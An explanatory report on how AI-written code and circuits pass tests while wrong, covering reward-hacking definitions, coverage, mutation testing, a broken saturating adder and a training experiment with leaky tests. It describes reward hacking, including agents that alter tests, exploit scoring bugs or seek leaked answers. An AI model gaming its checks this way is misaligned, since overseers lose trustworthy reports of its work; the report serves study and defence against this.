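# When AI-generated code passes its tests but is wrong: reward hacking, test coverage and equivalence checking

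## How code can pass its tests and still be wrong

Large language models can write programs from plain-language descriptions, and the people who build and use these models judge the programs mostly by running tests. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with an expected answer. Most programs have far too many possible inputs to test them all, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. This problem is as old as programming, but AI-written code adds a further difficulty, because developers also use test results to train the models and to choose among their outputs. A wrong program that passes the tests is then rewarded as much as a right one, and a process that optimizes hard for passing tests tends to find such programs. Researchers call this reward hacking, though they disagree about how broadly the term applies.

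### Specifications, tests and reference designs

A specification states what a program or circuit should do. It may be a paragraph of English, a bug report or a set of formulas. A test suite usually captures only part of the specification, as a finite set of inputs and a way for a machine to judge the outputs. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which describes how Alibaba's model developers reward coding agents, calls tests and other automatic checks "proxies for intent, never the intent itself". The team calls a wrong program that the tests accept a false positive, and a correct program that they reject a false negative. Some of the suites the team examined expected a typo from the original code, so a solution with the correct spelling would fail.

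The team builds its training tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, and keeps a test suite only if the old code fails it and the repaired code passes. This shows that the tests can distinguish these two versions, but not how they would treat the thousands of other versions a model might write.

Developers often split tests into visible tests, which the code generator can see or run while it works, and held-out tests, which they keep back to check the result. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, splits them by content. For a database, the visible tests cover each kind of query separately, and the held-out tests combine several kinds in one query, as a real user would.

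Many checks also rely on a reference design, an implementation that the developers trust to be correct. Sometimes this is just the code before optimisation. *ARES* (2026) uses language models to optimise circuits by rewriting them, and every rewrite has to match the original's outputs on 10,000 random inputs. Random inputs cannot exercise every structure in a circuit, so the system also runs a formal equivalence check, which either proves that two designs behave alike on every input or finds an input on which they differ. These comparisons only test whether behaviour has changed, so an equivalent rewrite keeps any bugs in the original.

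### What developers do with a test result

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely in future. Tests are an easy way to supply that reward. Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026), in *VeriInteresting*, a comparison of models that write circuit descriptions, give the example of VeriReason, whose developers trained it on the output of test runs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that if a fixed test suite accepts a wrong program, it accepts that program every time it appears. Random grading errors average out over a long training run, but this error rewards the same mistake each time.

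A system can also use test results to filter code, without any training. A model writes several candidates, and the system discards those that fail. *PRISM* (2026), another circuit optimiser, screens its candidates this way before measuring them. Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability p, and wrong but passes the tests with probability q. If the system resamples until an attempt passes, the result is correct with probability p/(p + q). For p = 0.2 and q = 0.05 that is 80 per cent, however many attempts the system makes. Zhang cites earlier work by Stroebl and colleagues that found this limit in practice.

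Finally, wrong code that passes its tests raises published benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with tests, and its score is usually the share of tasks on which a model's code passes. VerilogEval, a standard benchmark for hardware code, has 156 tasks. According to Collini and colleagues, it counts a design as correct if its outputs match those of a reference solution on a fixed set of test inputs. Buyers and developers use such scores to compare models, but they can't tell from a score how many of the passes are false positives.

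### Circuits written as text

The problem is clearest in hardware. A digital circuit consists of logic gates, which each combine a few bits into one, and registers, which hold bits from one clock tick to the next. Engineers describe the circuit as text at register-transfer level (RTL), usually in Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. The text lists the registers and the logic that values pass through between them. RTL looks like a program, but its lines describe pieces of hardware that all operate at the same time.

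Before a factory makes the chip, engineers run the RTL in a simulator, which is software that computes what the circuit would output. The test suite for a circuit is called a testbench. *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which engineers write a separate executable model of the expected behaviour, and the testbench gives the model and the circuit the same inputs and compares their outputs. The model has to specify details that ordinary programs leave unspecified, such as the width of each number in bits and the result of an overflow. For example, 200 + 100 is 300 in Python, but the result in a circuit depends on how many wires carry the answer.

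Synthesis then translates the RTL into a network of gates chosen from a library of parts that a factory can make. The circuit's power, performance (the delay along the slowest path, which limits the clock speed) and area, together called PPA, become apparent only at this stage. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Alpha-RTL* that a multiplier can pass every test and still be 30 per cent larger or slower than a well-made one. They multiply area, delay and power into a single figure and train a model to reduce it.

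This second objective separates hardware from most software work. A web developer can usually stop once the code passes its tests, but a circuit designer keeps improving the design, often by deleting logic, because every gate adds to the manufacturing cost and energy use of every chip. Synthesis tools also remove redundant logic, but they follow rules that preserve behaviour. A language model that rewrites RTL isn't bound by such rules, and the testbench is often the only check on whether its simplifications have broken the circuit.

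### An adder that no longer saturates

Take a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Eight bits can hold the values 0 to 255, so some sums will not fit. The specification says that the adder must saturate: any sum above 255 should come out as 255. Image and audio circuits often need this, since a pixel that is too bright should stay white and not wrap round to black. The heart of the RTL is four statements long:

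```verilog
sum = a + b;        // nine bits wide, so nothing is lost yet
y   = sum[7:0];     // the output takes the lowest eight bits
if (sum > 255)
    y = 255;        // saturate
```

The testbench uses only operands below 128, so the largest sum it can produce is 127 + 127 = 254, which fits in eight bits. An optimiser trying to shrink the circuit deletes the last two statements. This removes the ninth bit of the sum and the eight OR gates, one per output bit, that force the output to 255 on overflow. The circuit still passes every test, and it is smaller and probably faster because the output no longer has to wait for the overflow signal.

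The new circuit computes 200 + 100 as 44. The correct sum, 300, needs nine bits, and the circuit drops the ninth, which is worth 256. It gives a wrong answer whenever the sum exceeds 255, which happens for 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs of operands, or just under half. More tests with both operands below 128 would not help, since the circuit adds all 16,384 of those pairs correctly. A single test with a sum above 255 would have caught the fault.

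Engineers have a standard way to find gaps like this one, which is to measure coverage, the share of a design's lines, branches or states that the tests exercise. On the original adder, the tests execute three of the four statements, and a coverage report would show that the saturating assignment never runs. The shortened adder omits that assignment, so the tests execute both of its statements and line coverage is complete.

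Coverage of the submitted code therefore rewards deleting the saturating branch, and this measure is in regular use. Wu and colleagues report the line coverage that a model's own testbench achieves on the model's own RTL, but they do not use it to decide whether a design is correct. Their evaluator compares the design with a hidden reference model and searches for inputs that reach unvisited cases in either the reference or the submission. For the adder, the reference would still contain the saturating branch, so the search could target it.

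### Four routes to an undeserved pass

The adder could have ended up wrong in other ways, and they call for different remedies.

An honest mistake can also pass the tests, without an optimiser exploiting them. Suppose the designer writes `sum > 256` by mistake. The circuit then fails only when the operands add up to exactly 256, where it returns 0. The testbench above would miss this error, and better tests are the obvious remedy. Zhang studied wrong programs that look like sincere attempts, and distinguishes them from engineered exploits, which leave a visible trace in the code.

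Code can also pass the visible tests without containing a general solution. In the extreme case, the adder is a table that lists the answers to the test inputs and returns 0 for everything else. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for this sort of behaviour, counts such hardcoding as reward hacking. It places "heuristic solutions" in a grey area. For example, a program might solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed guess for large ones, which could be seen as a best effort on a problem the model cannot solve. Held-out tests usually expose a table of answers, but they are less likely to catch a guess that is right for most inputs.

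The adder lost untested behaviour because dropping it improved another objective. The resulting code contains nothing suspicious. It is shorter and cleaner than the original, and it would pass held-out tests as readily as the visible ones if they came from the same range of operands. Selection does more harm here than in the simple filter, because a system that keeps the smallest passing candidate will tend to choose one with missing logic over all the correct ones. If we assume for simplicity that such a candidate always wins, and keep q at 0.05 as before, a search over 50 candidates ends with a wrong circuit 92 per cent of the time.

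The reward that Zhou and colleagues use can strongly favor a broken design over a correct one. It adds 0.1 for code that compiles, 1 for passing simulation, and 10 times the ratio of the reference design's cost to the candidate's. A correct adder that matches the reference's cost earns about 11. If the deletion cuts the combined cost by a third, the broken adder earns about 16. A design that fails simulation never reaches the cost stage, but the testbench can only catch errors on the inputs it contains.

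Finally, an agent can get around the tests instead of solving the problem. If it has enough access to its environment, it may alter the tests or find a finished answer that the developers did not mean it to see. The code it submits may even be correct. Stronger tests do little to prevent this, so developers have to limit what the agent can access and review the record of what it did.

### The dispute over the term

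In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They apply the term when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true one, whatever the motive. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true reward. They show that this condition is strict, because if every possible policy is allowed, including random ones, two different rewards meet it only when one of them is constant.

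Zhao and colleagues build on this definition and measure reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests, which anyone can compute without guessing at intentions. Their held-out tests add no new requirements, so a positive gap shows that the program falls short of its specification. They also claim that the gap reflects the agent gaming the tests, but the gap alone can't establish this, because an honest bug produces one too. Gabor and colleagues found errors in both directions, with sincere solutions failing one held-out test and three heuristic solutions passing all of them. Bhadra (2026) also defines reward hacking by outcome in *GateTruth*, a study of how many faults hardware testbenches catch. He calls it reward hacking when a design loses functionality to save area, whether or not anyone intended it.

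Other sources reserve the term "reward hacking" for active exploitation. *The Verification Horizon* treats it as a special case of the false positive. Ordinary false positives arise passively, from causes such as thin test coverage, while hacking begins when the agent seeks out leaked information. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the advanced-model evaluator METR, likewise describes systems that exploit bugs in the scoring code or subvert the task set-up. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues use "unearned pass" for the broad category and count a case as a reward-hacking violation only where the record shows a concrete mechanism, intent, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

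Reward hacking can also be defined by the agent's actions alone. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any forbidden edit to the tests as hacking, even when the submitted answer is correct, on the grounds that the agent's instructions prohibit actions, not results. Under this definition, the broken adder does not count as hacking because it involved no edits to the tests.

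The LessWrong essay *confusion around the term reward hacking* makes a separate complaint about the word "reward". It distinguishes exploiting a badly specified training reward from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task set in a prompt. The two often occur together, but a model can game a task for reasons unrelated to a faulty reward, so catching it doing so reveals little about how it was trained. METR concedes part of this in a footnote, noting that the models it tests receive no reward for their scores.

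The adder fits these finer categories badly, because the same deletion, which makes the circuit return 44, could arise in different ways. Zhou and colleagues' method updates the model's weights on each design, so there the deletion would count as exploiting a training reward. *PRISM* prompts a ready-made model for rewrites and selects among them, so the deletion could survive with no training on the adder and no intent to cheat.

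In this report, reward hacking means getting a high score on the measure being optimised without doing what the measure was meant to stand for, whatever the cause. "False positive" means any wrong program that the tests accept, including one that nobody was optimising. "Active exploitation" means that a source has evidence that an agent targeted the check itself. An agent that edits its tests and still delivers correct code has broken a rule, but it has not reward hacked in this sense. Because the definition is broad, a high rate of reward hacking may reflect incomplete tests and a weak model, and is not on its own evidence that the model is inclined to cheat.

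## What a finite set of tests can establish

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Edsger Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that a computer's circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers worked. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but users need every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which they will need. A tester who looks only at inputs and outputs can check just a tiny sample and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...", and concluded that a convincing case for correctness has to draw on the program's internal structure.

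The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying them all, so "never" is a little too strong. The saturating adder has 65,536 pairs of operands, which a computer can test in moments. Faster machines have made it feasible to test even Dijkstra's multiplier this way, in about 208 days at a billion multiplications a second. But two double-precision numbers have 2^104 combinations of digits, even ignoring their exponents, and testing those at the same speed would take some 640 trillion years. Circuits with registers are even harder to test exhaustively, because their output depends on earlier inputs and the tester has to try sequences.

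### When a pass would be conclusive

In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart studied when passing a smaller test set would prove a program correct. They call the rule for choosing test sets a criterion. Bougé restates their definitions in formal logic in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (1985). A criterion is reliable if the program either passes all the test sets that satisfy the criterion or fails all of them. It is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, the program fails at least one test set that satisfies the criterion. A criterion with both properties is called ideal.

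A program is correct if it passes even one test set that satisfies an ideal criterion. Suppose it passed such a set but was wrong on some input. Because the criterion is valid, the program would fail some other set that satisfies it. Because the criterion is also reliable, the program would then have to fail the first set too, which contradicts the assumption that it passed.

The testbench for the adder that lost its saturating branch followed the criterion "both operands below 128". The faulty adder passes every test set that meets this criterion, so the criterion is reliable but not valid. The criterion "any one pair of operands" is valid but not reliable, because the adder passes on 3 + 4 and fails on 200 + 100. The criterion "at least one pair that adds up to more than 255" is ideal for this adder, which fails every such set. It isn't ideal for the adder in which the designer typed `sum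 > 256` by mistake, because that adder passes on 200 + 100 and fails on 128 + 128.

Whether a criterion is ideal depends on the faults in the program, which the tester does not know. Only exhaustive testing is ideal for every program. Bougé divides testing into running the tests, which a machine can do, and proving that the criterion is ideal. He concludes that testing is a special case of proof.

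In practice, testers assume that a program's results on some inputs carry over to others. Weyuker and Ostrand, whose work Bougé describes, suggested dividing the inputs into groups such that a program that is right on one member of a group is right on all of them, so that one test per group is enough. Bernot (1991) makes such assumptions part of the definition of a test set, which is meaningful only together with hypotheses about the program and a way to judge its outputs. If a person wrote an addition function in good faith, it is often reasonable to assume that 10 + 10 and 10 + 11 take the same path through the code, but if the program is just a table of stored answers, the assumption is false for every group with more than one member.

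### Who decides what the right output is

Testing researchers call the procedure that judges an output a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They define two properties of an oracle by comparing it with an imaginary judge that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They note that in general an oracle cannot be both. An unsound oracle produces false positives however well the tester chooses the inputs, and an incomplete one produces false negatives, like the test suites that required a typo.

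A developer can introduce both faults at once by carelessly recording the outputs of the shortened adder as the expected answers. The oracle then accepts 44 as the sum of 200 and 100 and rejects any adder that saturates properly.

Most of the publications that Barr and colleagues surveyed use an oracle taken from a formal specification (317) or derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the system (245). Another 76 rely on behavior that is wrong under any specification, such as a crash, and 56 deal with having no automatic oracle. Barr and colleagues write that testers in industry usually have no formal specification and must check the outputs by hand.

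Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any input. Whether it catches a bug depends on the relation. Swapping the operands should not change a sum, and the shortened adder satisfies this for all 65,536 pairs. For example, 200 + 100 and 100 + 200 both give 44. Raising an operand should never lower the result, but the shortened adder violates this relation, since 127 + 128 gives 255 and 128 + 128 gives 0.

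### The odds of hitting a fault by chance

Suppose that a design is wrong on a fraction p of its inputs, that the tester draws each test at random with every input equally likely, and that the oracle is right. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one test finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

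The shortened adder is wrong on 49.8 per cent of operand pairs, so one random test exposes it about half the time and ten expose it 99.9 per cent of the time. But if a fault affects only one input in 65,536, as in a circuit that mishandles one particular 16-bit command, a testbench of 1,050 random tests has a 1.6 per cent chance of finding it.

By the same formula, if a design passes n random tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on no more than about 3/n of its inputs. For the 10,000 random inputs that *ARES* uses, that limit is about 0.03 per cent. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and 0.03 per cent of them is more than five quadrillion.

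Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a well-documented division fault that few inputs triggered. The chip looked up successive digits of the quotient in a table of 2,048 entries, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. Errors were rare even though about one entry in 410 was wrong. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip under a microscope, explains that a division reaches one of those five entries only after an unlikely run of carries over several steps in a row.

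Intel estimated that the flawed Pentium divides inaccurately for 1.14 × 10^-10 of operand pairs, or about one in nine billion. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, 1994) reports that this agreed with more than a trillion test divisions by Intel. A trillion random divisions at that rate would produce about 114 errors, enough to estimate it to within roughly 10 per cent. Pratt checked the figure independently in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (2005), using a model of the divider. He counted 7,863 failures among the 2^46 possible pairs of single-precision operands, with the quotient taken to double precision. This gives a rate of 1.12 × 10^-10, within 2 per cent of Intel's figure.

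| Fault | Share of inputs affected | Chance that 1,050 random tests find it | Random tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder without saturation | 49.8% | almost certain | 5 |
| Adder with `sum > 256` | 0.39% | 98% | 769 |
| One input in 65,536 | 0.0015% | 1.6% | about 196,000 |
| Pentium division | one in 9 billion | one in 8 million | about 26 billion |

By Pratt's timing, a real Pentium would take under four hours to do 26 billion divisions. Before the chip exists, engineers have only a simulator, and at a thousand simulated divisions a second the same run would take about ten months. The circuit in the third row has only 65,536 inputs. Trying each one once is certain to find the fault, and takes a third as many tests as random drawing needs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, because random drawing repeats inputs.

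All these figures depend on drawing inputs uniformly, but real inputs are not uniform. Pratt subtracted a millionth from integers below 100 and then divided them, and about one division in 400 had an error of at least one part in a million. With such inputs, 1,050 tests would have about a 93 per cent chance of exposing the Pentium's flaw. The same uncertainty contributed to a public dispute in 1994. Intel estimated that a spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold Pentium machines but also made a competing processor, estimated once in 24 days. IBM assumed far more divisions a day and operands far more likely to trigger the error. Gwennap thought IBM's estimate untenable, but also wrote that nobody could model the true distribution of operands.

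Pratt also argued that engineers who believe a table entry is unreachable will not write a test for it, so a hand-designed plan to exercise every reachable part will miss the parts they have wrongly ruled out. He thought random tests were more likely to hit them.

Robert Colwell, the architect of a later Intel processor, said the bug arose because managers pressed the engineers to shrink the table and a faulty proof convinced them that the smaller version was safe. That would make the bug a precedent for the shortened adder, but *Intel's $475 million error* rejects his account, partly because the faulty table had eight unused rows that anyone trying to save space could have removed. Intel's correction filled all the unused entries with 2, which made the circuit simpler by cutting the rows in use from 112 to 74.

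### What coverage measures

Engineers cannot calculate p for a fault they have not found, so they measure coverage instead. Line coverage is the share of lines that run at least once. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes of each decision that occur, so an `if` statement counts fully only when its condition has been both true and false. Toggle coverage, which is specific to hardware, is the share of signal bits that change both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. For functional coverage, engineers list the situations that the specification makes important and record which ones the tests reach.

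An optimiser that deletes logic affects these measures differently, as the adder shows. Suppose the testbench tries every pair of operands below 128, and the engineers have listed two cases for functional coverage: a sum that fits in eight bits and a sum that does not.

| Coverage | Original adder | Shortened adder |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 of 4 statements | 2 of 2 |
| Branch | 1 of 2 outcomes | no branches left |
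| Toggle | 30 of 33 bits | 30 of 32 bits |
| Functional | 1 of 2 situations | 1 of 2 situations |

Deleting the code also removes the branch coverage warning that overflow is untested, just as it does for line coverage. Toggle coverage still gives a partial warning, because it shows that the top bit of each operand never changes, and no rewrite can delete the circuit's inputs. But adding the tests 128 + 0 and 0 + 128 would bring the shortened adder to full toggle coverage without testing overflow. Functional coverage is based on the specification, so it keeps the warning if someone listed overflow as a case to test. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) state in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that coverage helps engineers find untested behaviour but no single metric can establish that verification is complete.

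Code may be wrong even if the tests execute it. Two tests, 10 + 10 and 200 + 100, give the adder with `sum > 256` full line and branch coverage, and it answers both correctly. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example in 1975 that testing every statement, every condition or every path is usually not enough. To catch a fault, a test must reach the faulty line with values that produce a wrong result, and that result must travel to an output that the testbench compares with the right answer. Line coverage records only that the test reached the line. A testbench that drives every input into a circuit but compares nothing has full coverage, yet it fails only if a fault causes a crash. Staats and colleagues (2011) showed in experiments that the number of random tests and the share of the program's internal state that the oracle inspects together affected how many faults were found.

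Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes measured how well coverage predicts fault detection in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014). They built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by drawing tests at random from each program's own suite, then counted how many planted faults each one caught. Bigger suites covered more code and caught more faults. But among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did. They recommended using coverage to find untested code, but not as a quality target.

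At the same conference, however, Rahul Gopinath, Carlos Jensen and Alex Groce reported that across hundreds of Java projects, statement coverage predicted fairly well the share of planted faults that tests caught. In 2020 Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues argued that researchers should not hold suite size fixed when they compare coverage with fault detection. Developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, so comparing suites of equal size leaves out part of what a coverage goal achieves in practice. The disagreement is about how much high coverage is worth. Low coverage is a good reason for worry on either view, since tests can't catch a fault in code they never run. None of these studies involved a code generator that could raise its own coverage by deleting the code it had not tested.

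### Planting faults on purpose

The planted faults in these studies were mutants, copies of a program that each contain one small deliberate change. Mutation testing runs the tests on every mutant and reports the kill rate, the share of mutants that the tests reject. Unlike coverage, the kill rate depends on the oracle as well as the inputs, so a testbench that never compares outputs with expected values normally has a kill rate of zero.

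An engineer might make five mutants of the correct adder. One subtracts instead of adding, one omits the saturating assignment, one compares the sum with 256, one saturates to 254, and one replaces `sum > 255` with `sum >= 255`. The testbench with operands below 128 kills only the first, or 20 per cent. The two tests that gave full line and branch coverage, 10 + 10 and 200 + 100, kill three of the five, and adding the test 128 + 128 kills a fourth.

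No test can kill the last mutant. The only sum it handles differently from the original is 255, and the output is 255 either way. This is called an equivalent mutant, and it makes 80 per cent the highest possible score here. An engineer who doesn't know whether a surviving mutant is equivalent may spend hours looking for a test that does not exist, or may overlook a real gap in the tests by assuming the mutant is harmless. For the adder, running all 65,536 possible inputs shows whether a mutant is equivalent. No method can always determine this for programs in general, and an early study of mutation testing by Budd (1980) includes an example in which equivalence is undecidable. For a circuit with a fixed number of registers, the answer is always computable, though the computation may be enormous. Equivalence checking is used to answer the same question when an optimiser rewrites a circuit.

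A high kill rate can be weaker evidence of correctness for AI-written code than for the programs on which researchers developed mutation testing. Bougé describes the method as considering a "neighbourhood of potential implementations" around the program. A high kill rate is good evidence if real faults resemble the mutants, as a programmer's slips often do. The three tests above kill every adder mutant that any test could kill, but a lookup table containing only those three answers also passes them. The table differs from a correct adder by much more than a slip, and optimising code to pass tests does not confine it to the neighbourhood that the mutants cover.

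### What a search does to the odds

The odds so far apply to one design and one set of tests, and they change when a system filters or searches many candidates. The rates in the examples below are hypothetical.

The chance that a program is correct, given that it passes its tests, depends on how often the model gets the task right as well as on how often the tests accept wrong programs. Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's programs are correct, and that the tests accept all of these and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 50 correct and 19 wrong ones pass, so about 72 per cent of the passing programs are correct. If the task is harder and only 1 per cent of the programs are correct, that share falls to about 34 per cent, assuming the tests still accept 2 per cent of the wrong ones. The rate at which wrong programs pass depends on both the tests and the mistakes the model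 makes.

Even if much stricter tests left each attempt only a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong and still passing, the chance of at least one such candidate in 3,200 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96 per cent. This is the formula for random tests, with attempts in place of tests and holes in the testbench in place of faults in the design.

Whether that candidate does any harm depends on how the system chooses among the passing designs. If 5 per cent of attempts are correct, the search produces about 160 correct designs and three wrong ones that pass, so picking one at random gives a wrong design about 2 per cent of the time. Always picking the smallest passing design raises this to 96 per cent if the wrong ones are smaller, as in the earlier search over 50 candidates.

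To bring that 96 per cent down to 5, the developer would need tests that let through about one-sixtieth as many wrong designs. If the wrong designs all failed on half their inputs, like the shortened adder, six more random tests would be enough. If they failed on one input in 65,536, the developer would need about 271,000 more. Adding random tests therefore quickly rules out faults that affect many inputs, but the search can still produce designs with faults that affect very few.

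Selection also invalidates the 95 per cent limit on undetected faults. If 3,200 candidate circuits are each wrong on a different 0.05 per cent of inputs, each has about a 0.7 per cent chance of passing 10,000 random tests, so about 21 will pass. The limit puts the fault in each of those 21 at no more than 0.03 per cent of inputs, which is false. The limit holds for a design that the developer fixed before drawing the tests, but these circuits were selected because they passed.

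Real attempts are not independent, although these sums assume they are. A system that keeps rewriting its best candidate carries any fault the tests missed into every later version, and a system that draws each new program from the same model will often get the same wrong program again. A developer can restore the limit by drawing 10,000 new random tests after the search has ended and running them only on the winner. These tests would expose a fault on 0.05 per cent of inputs more than 99 times in 100. If the winner fails and the developer resumes the search using those tests, they become part of the selection, and the next winner needs another fresh set.

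## Training experiments in which flawed tests set the reward

### Repair tools that passed by deleting code

Before language models could write usable code, researchers built tools that repaired buggy programs by trying many small edits and keeping any that made the program pass its tests. The developers of GenProg, the best known of these tools, reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. Zichao Qi, Fan Long and Martin Rinard re-examined those patches, and those of two similar tools, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of GenProg's patches gave the right output even on the tests used to select them. These patches were accepted partly because some test scripts checked only that the program exited normally. GenProg had a correct patch for only two bugs.

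Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi, Long and Rinard then built Kali, a tool that can only remove or skip code. It passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs and repaired three of them correctly, at least matching the tools that could make a much wider range of edits. The optimiser in the adder example was asked for a smaller circuit, but nobody asked for smaller programs here. Deletion worked because removing the code where a test fails often stops the failure, and the remaining tests still pass if none of them depends on that code.

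Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same weakness with held-out tests. They ran GenProg and a similar tool on buggy student programs from six introductory assignments. Each assignment had two independent test suites, so they used one to search for a patch and the other to evaluate it. For programs that already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. Searching with higher-coverage tests produced better patches. Students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse. On 778 student bugs from the same benchmark, Ke, Stolee and colleagues (2015) found that GenProg's patches passed an average of 68.7 per cent of independent tests.

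### From a test result to a change in the model

A repair tool forgets each search when it ends. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so a reward for a wrong program can affect what the model writes on later tasks. Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, set out as follows. The model writes a group of programs for one task, often eight. Program i gets a reward r_i of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The method then computes each program's advantage:

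A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely, and advantages further from zero have a stronger effect. A clipping rule limits how much changing a program's probability can improve the training objective in one update.

If k of the eight programs pass, each passing program has an advantage of √((8 − k)/k) and each failing one −√(k/(8 − k)). Suppose a model writes eight saturating adders, of which one is correct, one is the shortened adder that returns 44 for 200 + 100, and six fail on ordinary sums. With a test for overflow, only the correct adder passes, so it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. With the thin testbench, the shortened adder also passes, and both get +1.73. The false positive therefore rewards a wrong program and reduces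 the advantage of the correct one. If the group contains no correct adder, the shortened adder is the only one to pass the thin testbench and gets +2.65.

When all eight programs in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens when the tests reject all of them, including any correct ones. If the tests reject only some of the correct programs, those get the same negative advantage as wrong ones.

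Random grading errors do much less harm. If a grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 15 per cent of attempts, a correct program still earns 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.15. Zhang cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which training tolerated random errors up to about that rate with little loss. Persistent errors did more damage in controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Zhang also describes. The grader in those experiments accepted certain wrong answers every time. The models' progress stalled or collapsed, and the outcome depended more on which errors the grader accepted than on how many. Those errors were artificial, whereas Zhang set out to measure the errors in a test suite that people actually use.

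### An experiment with a leaky test suite

Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing them before seeing the data. The experiment compared two groups of training runs with the same starting model, tasks, random seeds and settings, but different tests. In the leaky runs, a program earned its reward by passing the roughly three tests per task supplied with MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. In the hardened runs, it had to pass about 105 machine-generated tests per task from an extension called MBPP+. These replaced the original tests, and the two sets share no tests for 313 of the 378 tasks.

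The main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, small by current standards. Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model of 1.3 billion parameters and a Llama model of 1 billion. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps on 250 tasks. Zhang evaluated the models on 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 tasks of a second benchmark, HumanEval+, always using the larger test suites.

For the main model, the hardened runs scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the other arm on the held-out tasks, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of up to 1.5 points would count as negligible. Both arms improved on the untrained model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out MBPP tasks, so failed training does not explain the small gap. But with five runs per arm, the experiment could not reliably detect a gap between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

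The leaky runs did reward wrong code. In the main model's runs, 2,821 rewarded programs, about 15 per cent of the total, failed the extra tests. Not all of these were wrong, because the extra tests also contain errors. Zhang classified all 2,821 under written rules and judged 1,342 to be wrong, which is about 7 per cent of all rewarded programs and 47.6 per cent of those that failed the extra tests. The latter figure started at 69 per cent and fell as the audit found more faults in the extra tests. It was 45 per cent for the DeepSeek model and 63 per cent for the Llama model, whose audit was the least thorough.

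These disputed passes did not become more common during training. They made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of the main model's training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference within the noise. The share was also flat for the Llama model and fell for the DeepSeek model. Zhang then trained the two smaller models for 800 steps and again found no increase, although the Llama runs would probably not have revealed a rise of four percentage points.

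Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models and found that they already made the same mistakes. On nine of the eleven tasks with the most persistent disputed passes, the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' disputed passes as of the trained models'. A scan for known cheating patterns found none. Zhang concludes that training on the leaky tests selected existing errors and did not introduce new ones. The update did sometimes favour disputed programs, since in 12 to 14 per cent of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was disputed.

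The larger suite mainly made the reward a more accurate measure. The leaky runs earned 8.4 points more reward during training, but this did not correspond to any measured gain in ability. The leaks could also be predicted before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. In the 77 training tasks that this check flagged, 45.9 per cent of the programs rewarded in training were disputed, compared with 2.1 per cent in the other 173. A developer could remove about half of the disputed passes by repairing the tests of 18 tasks.

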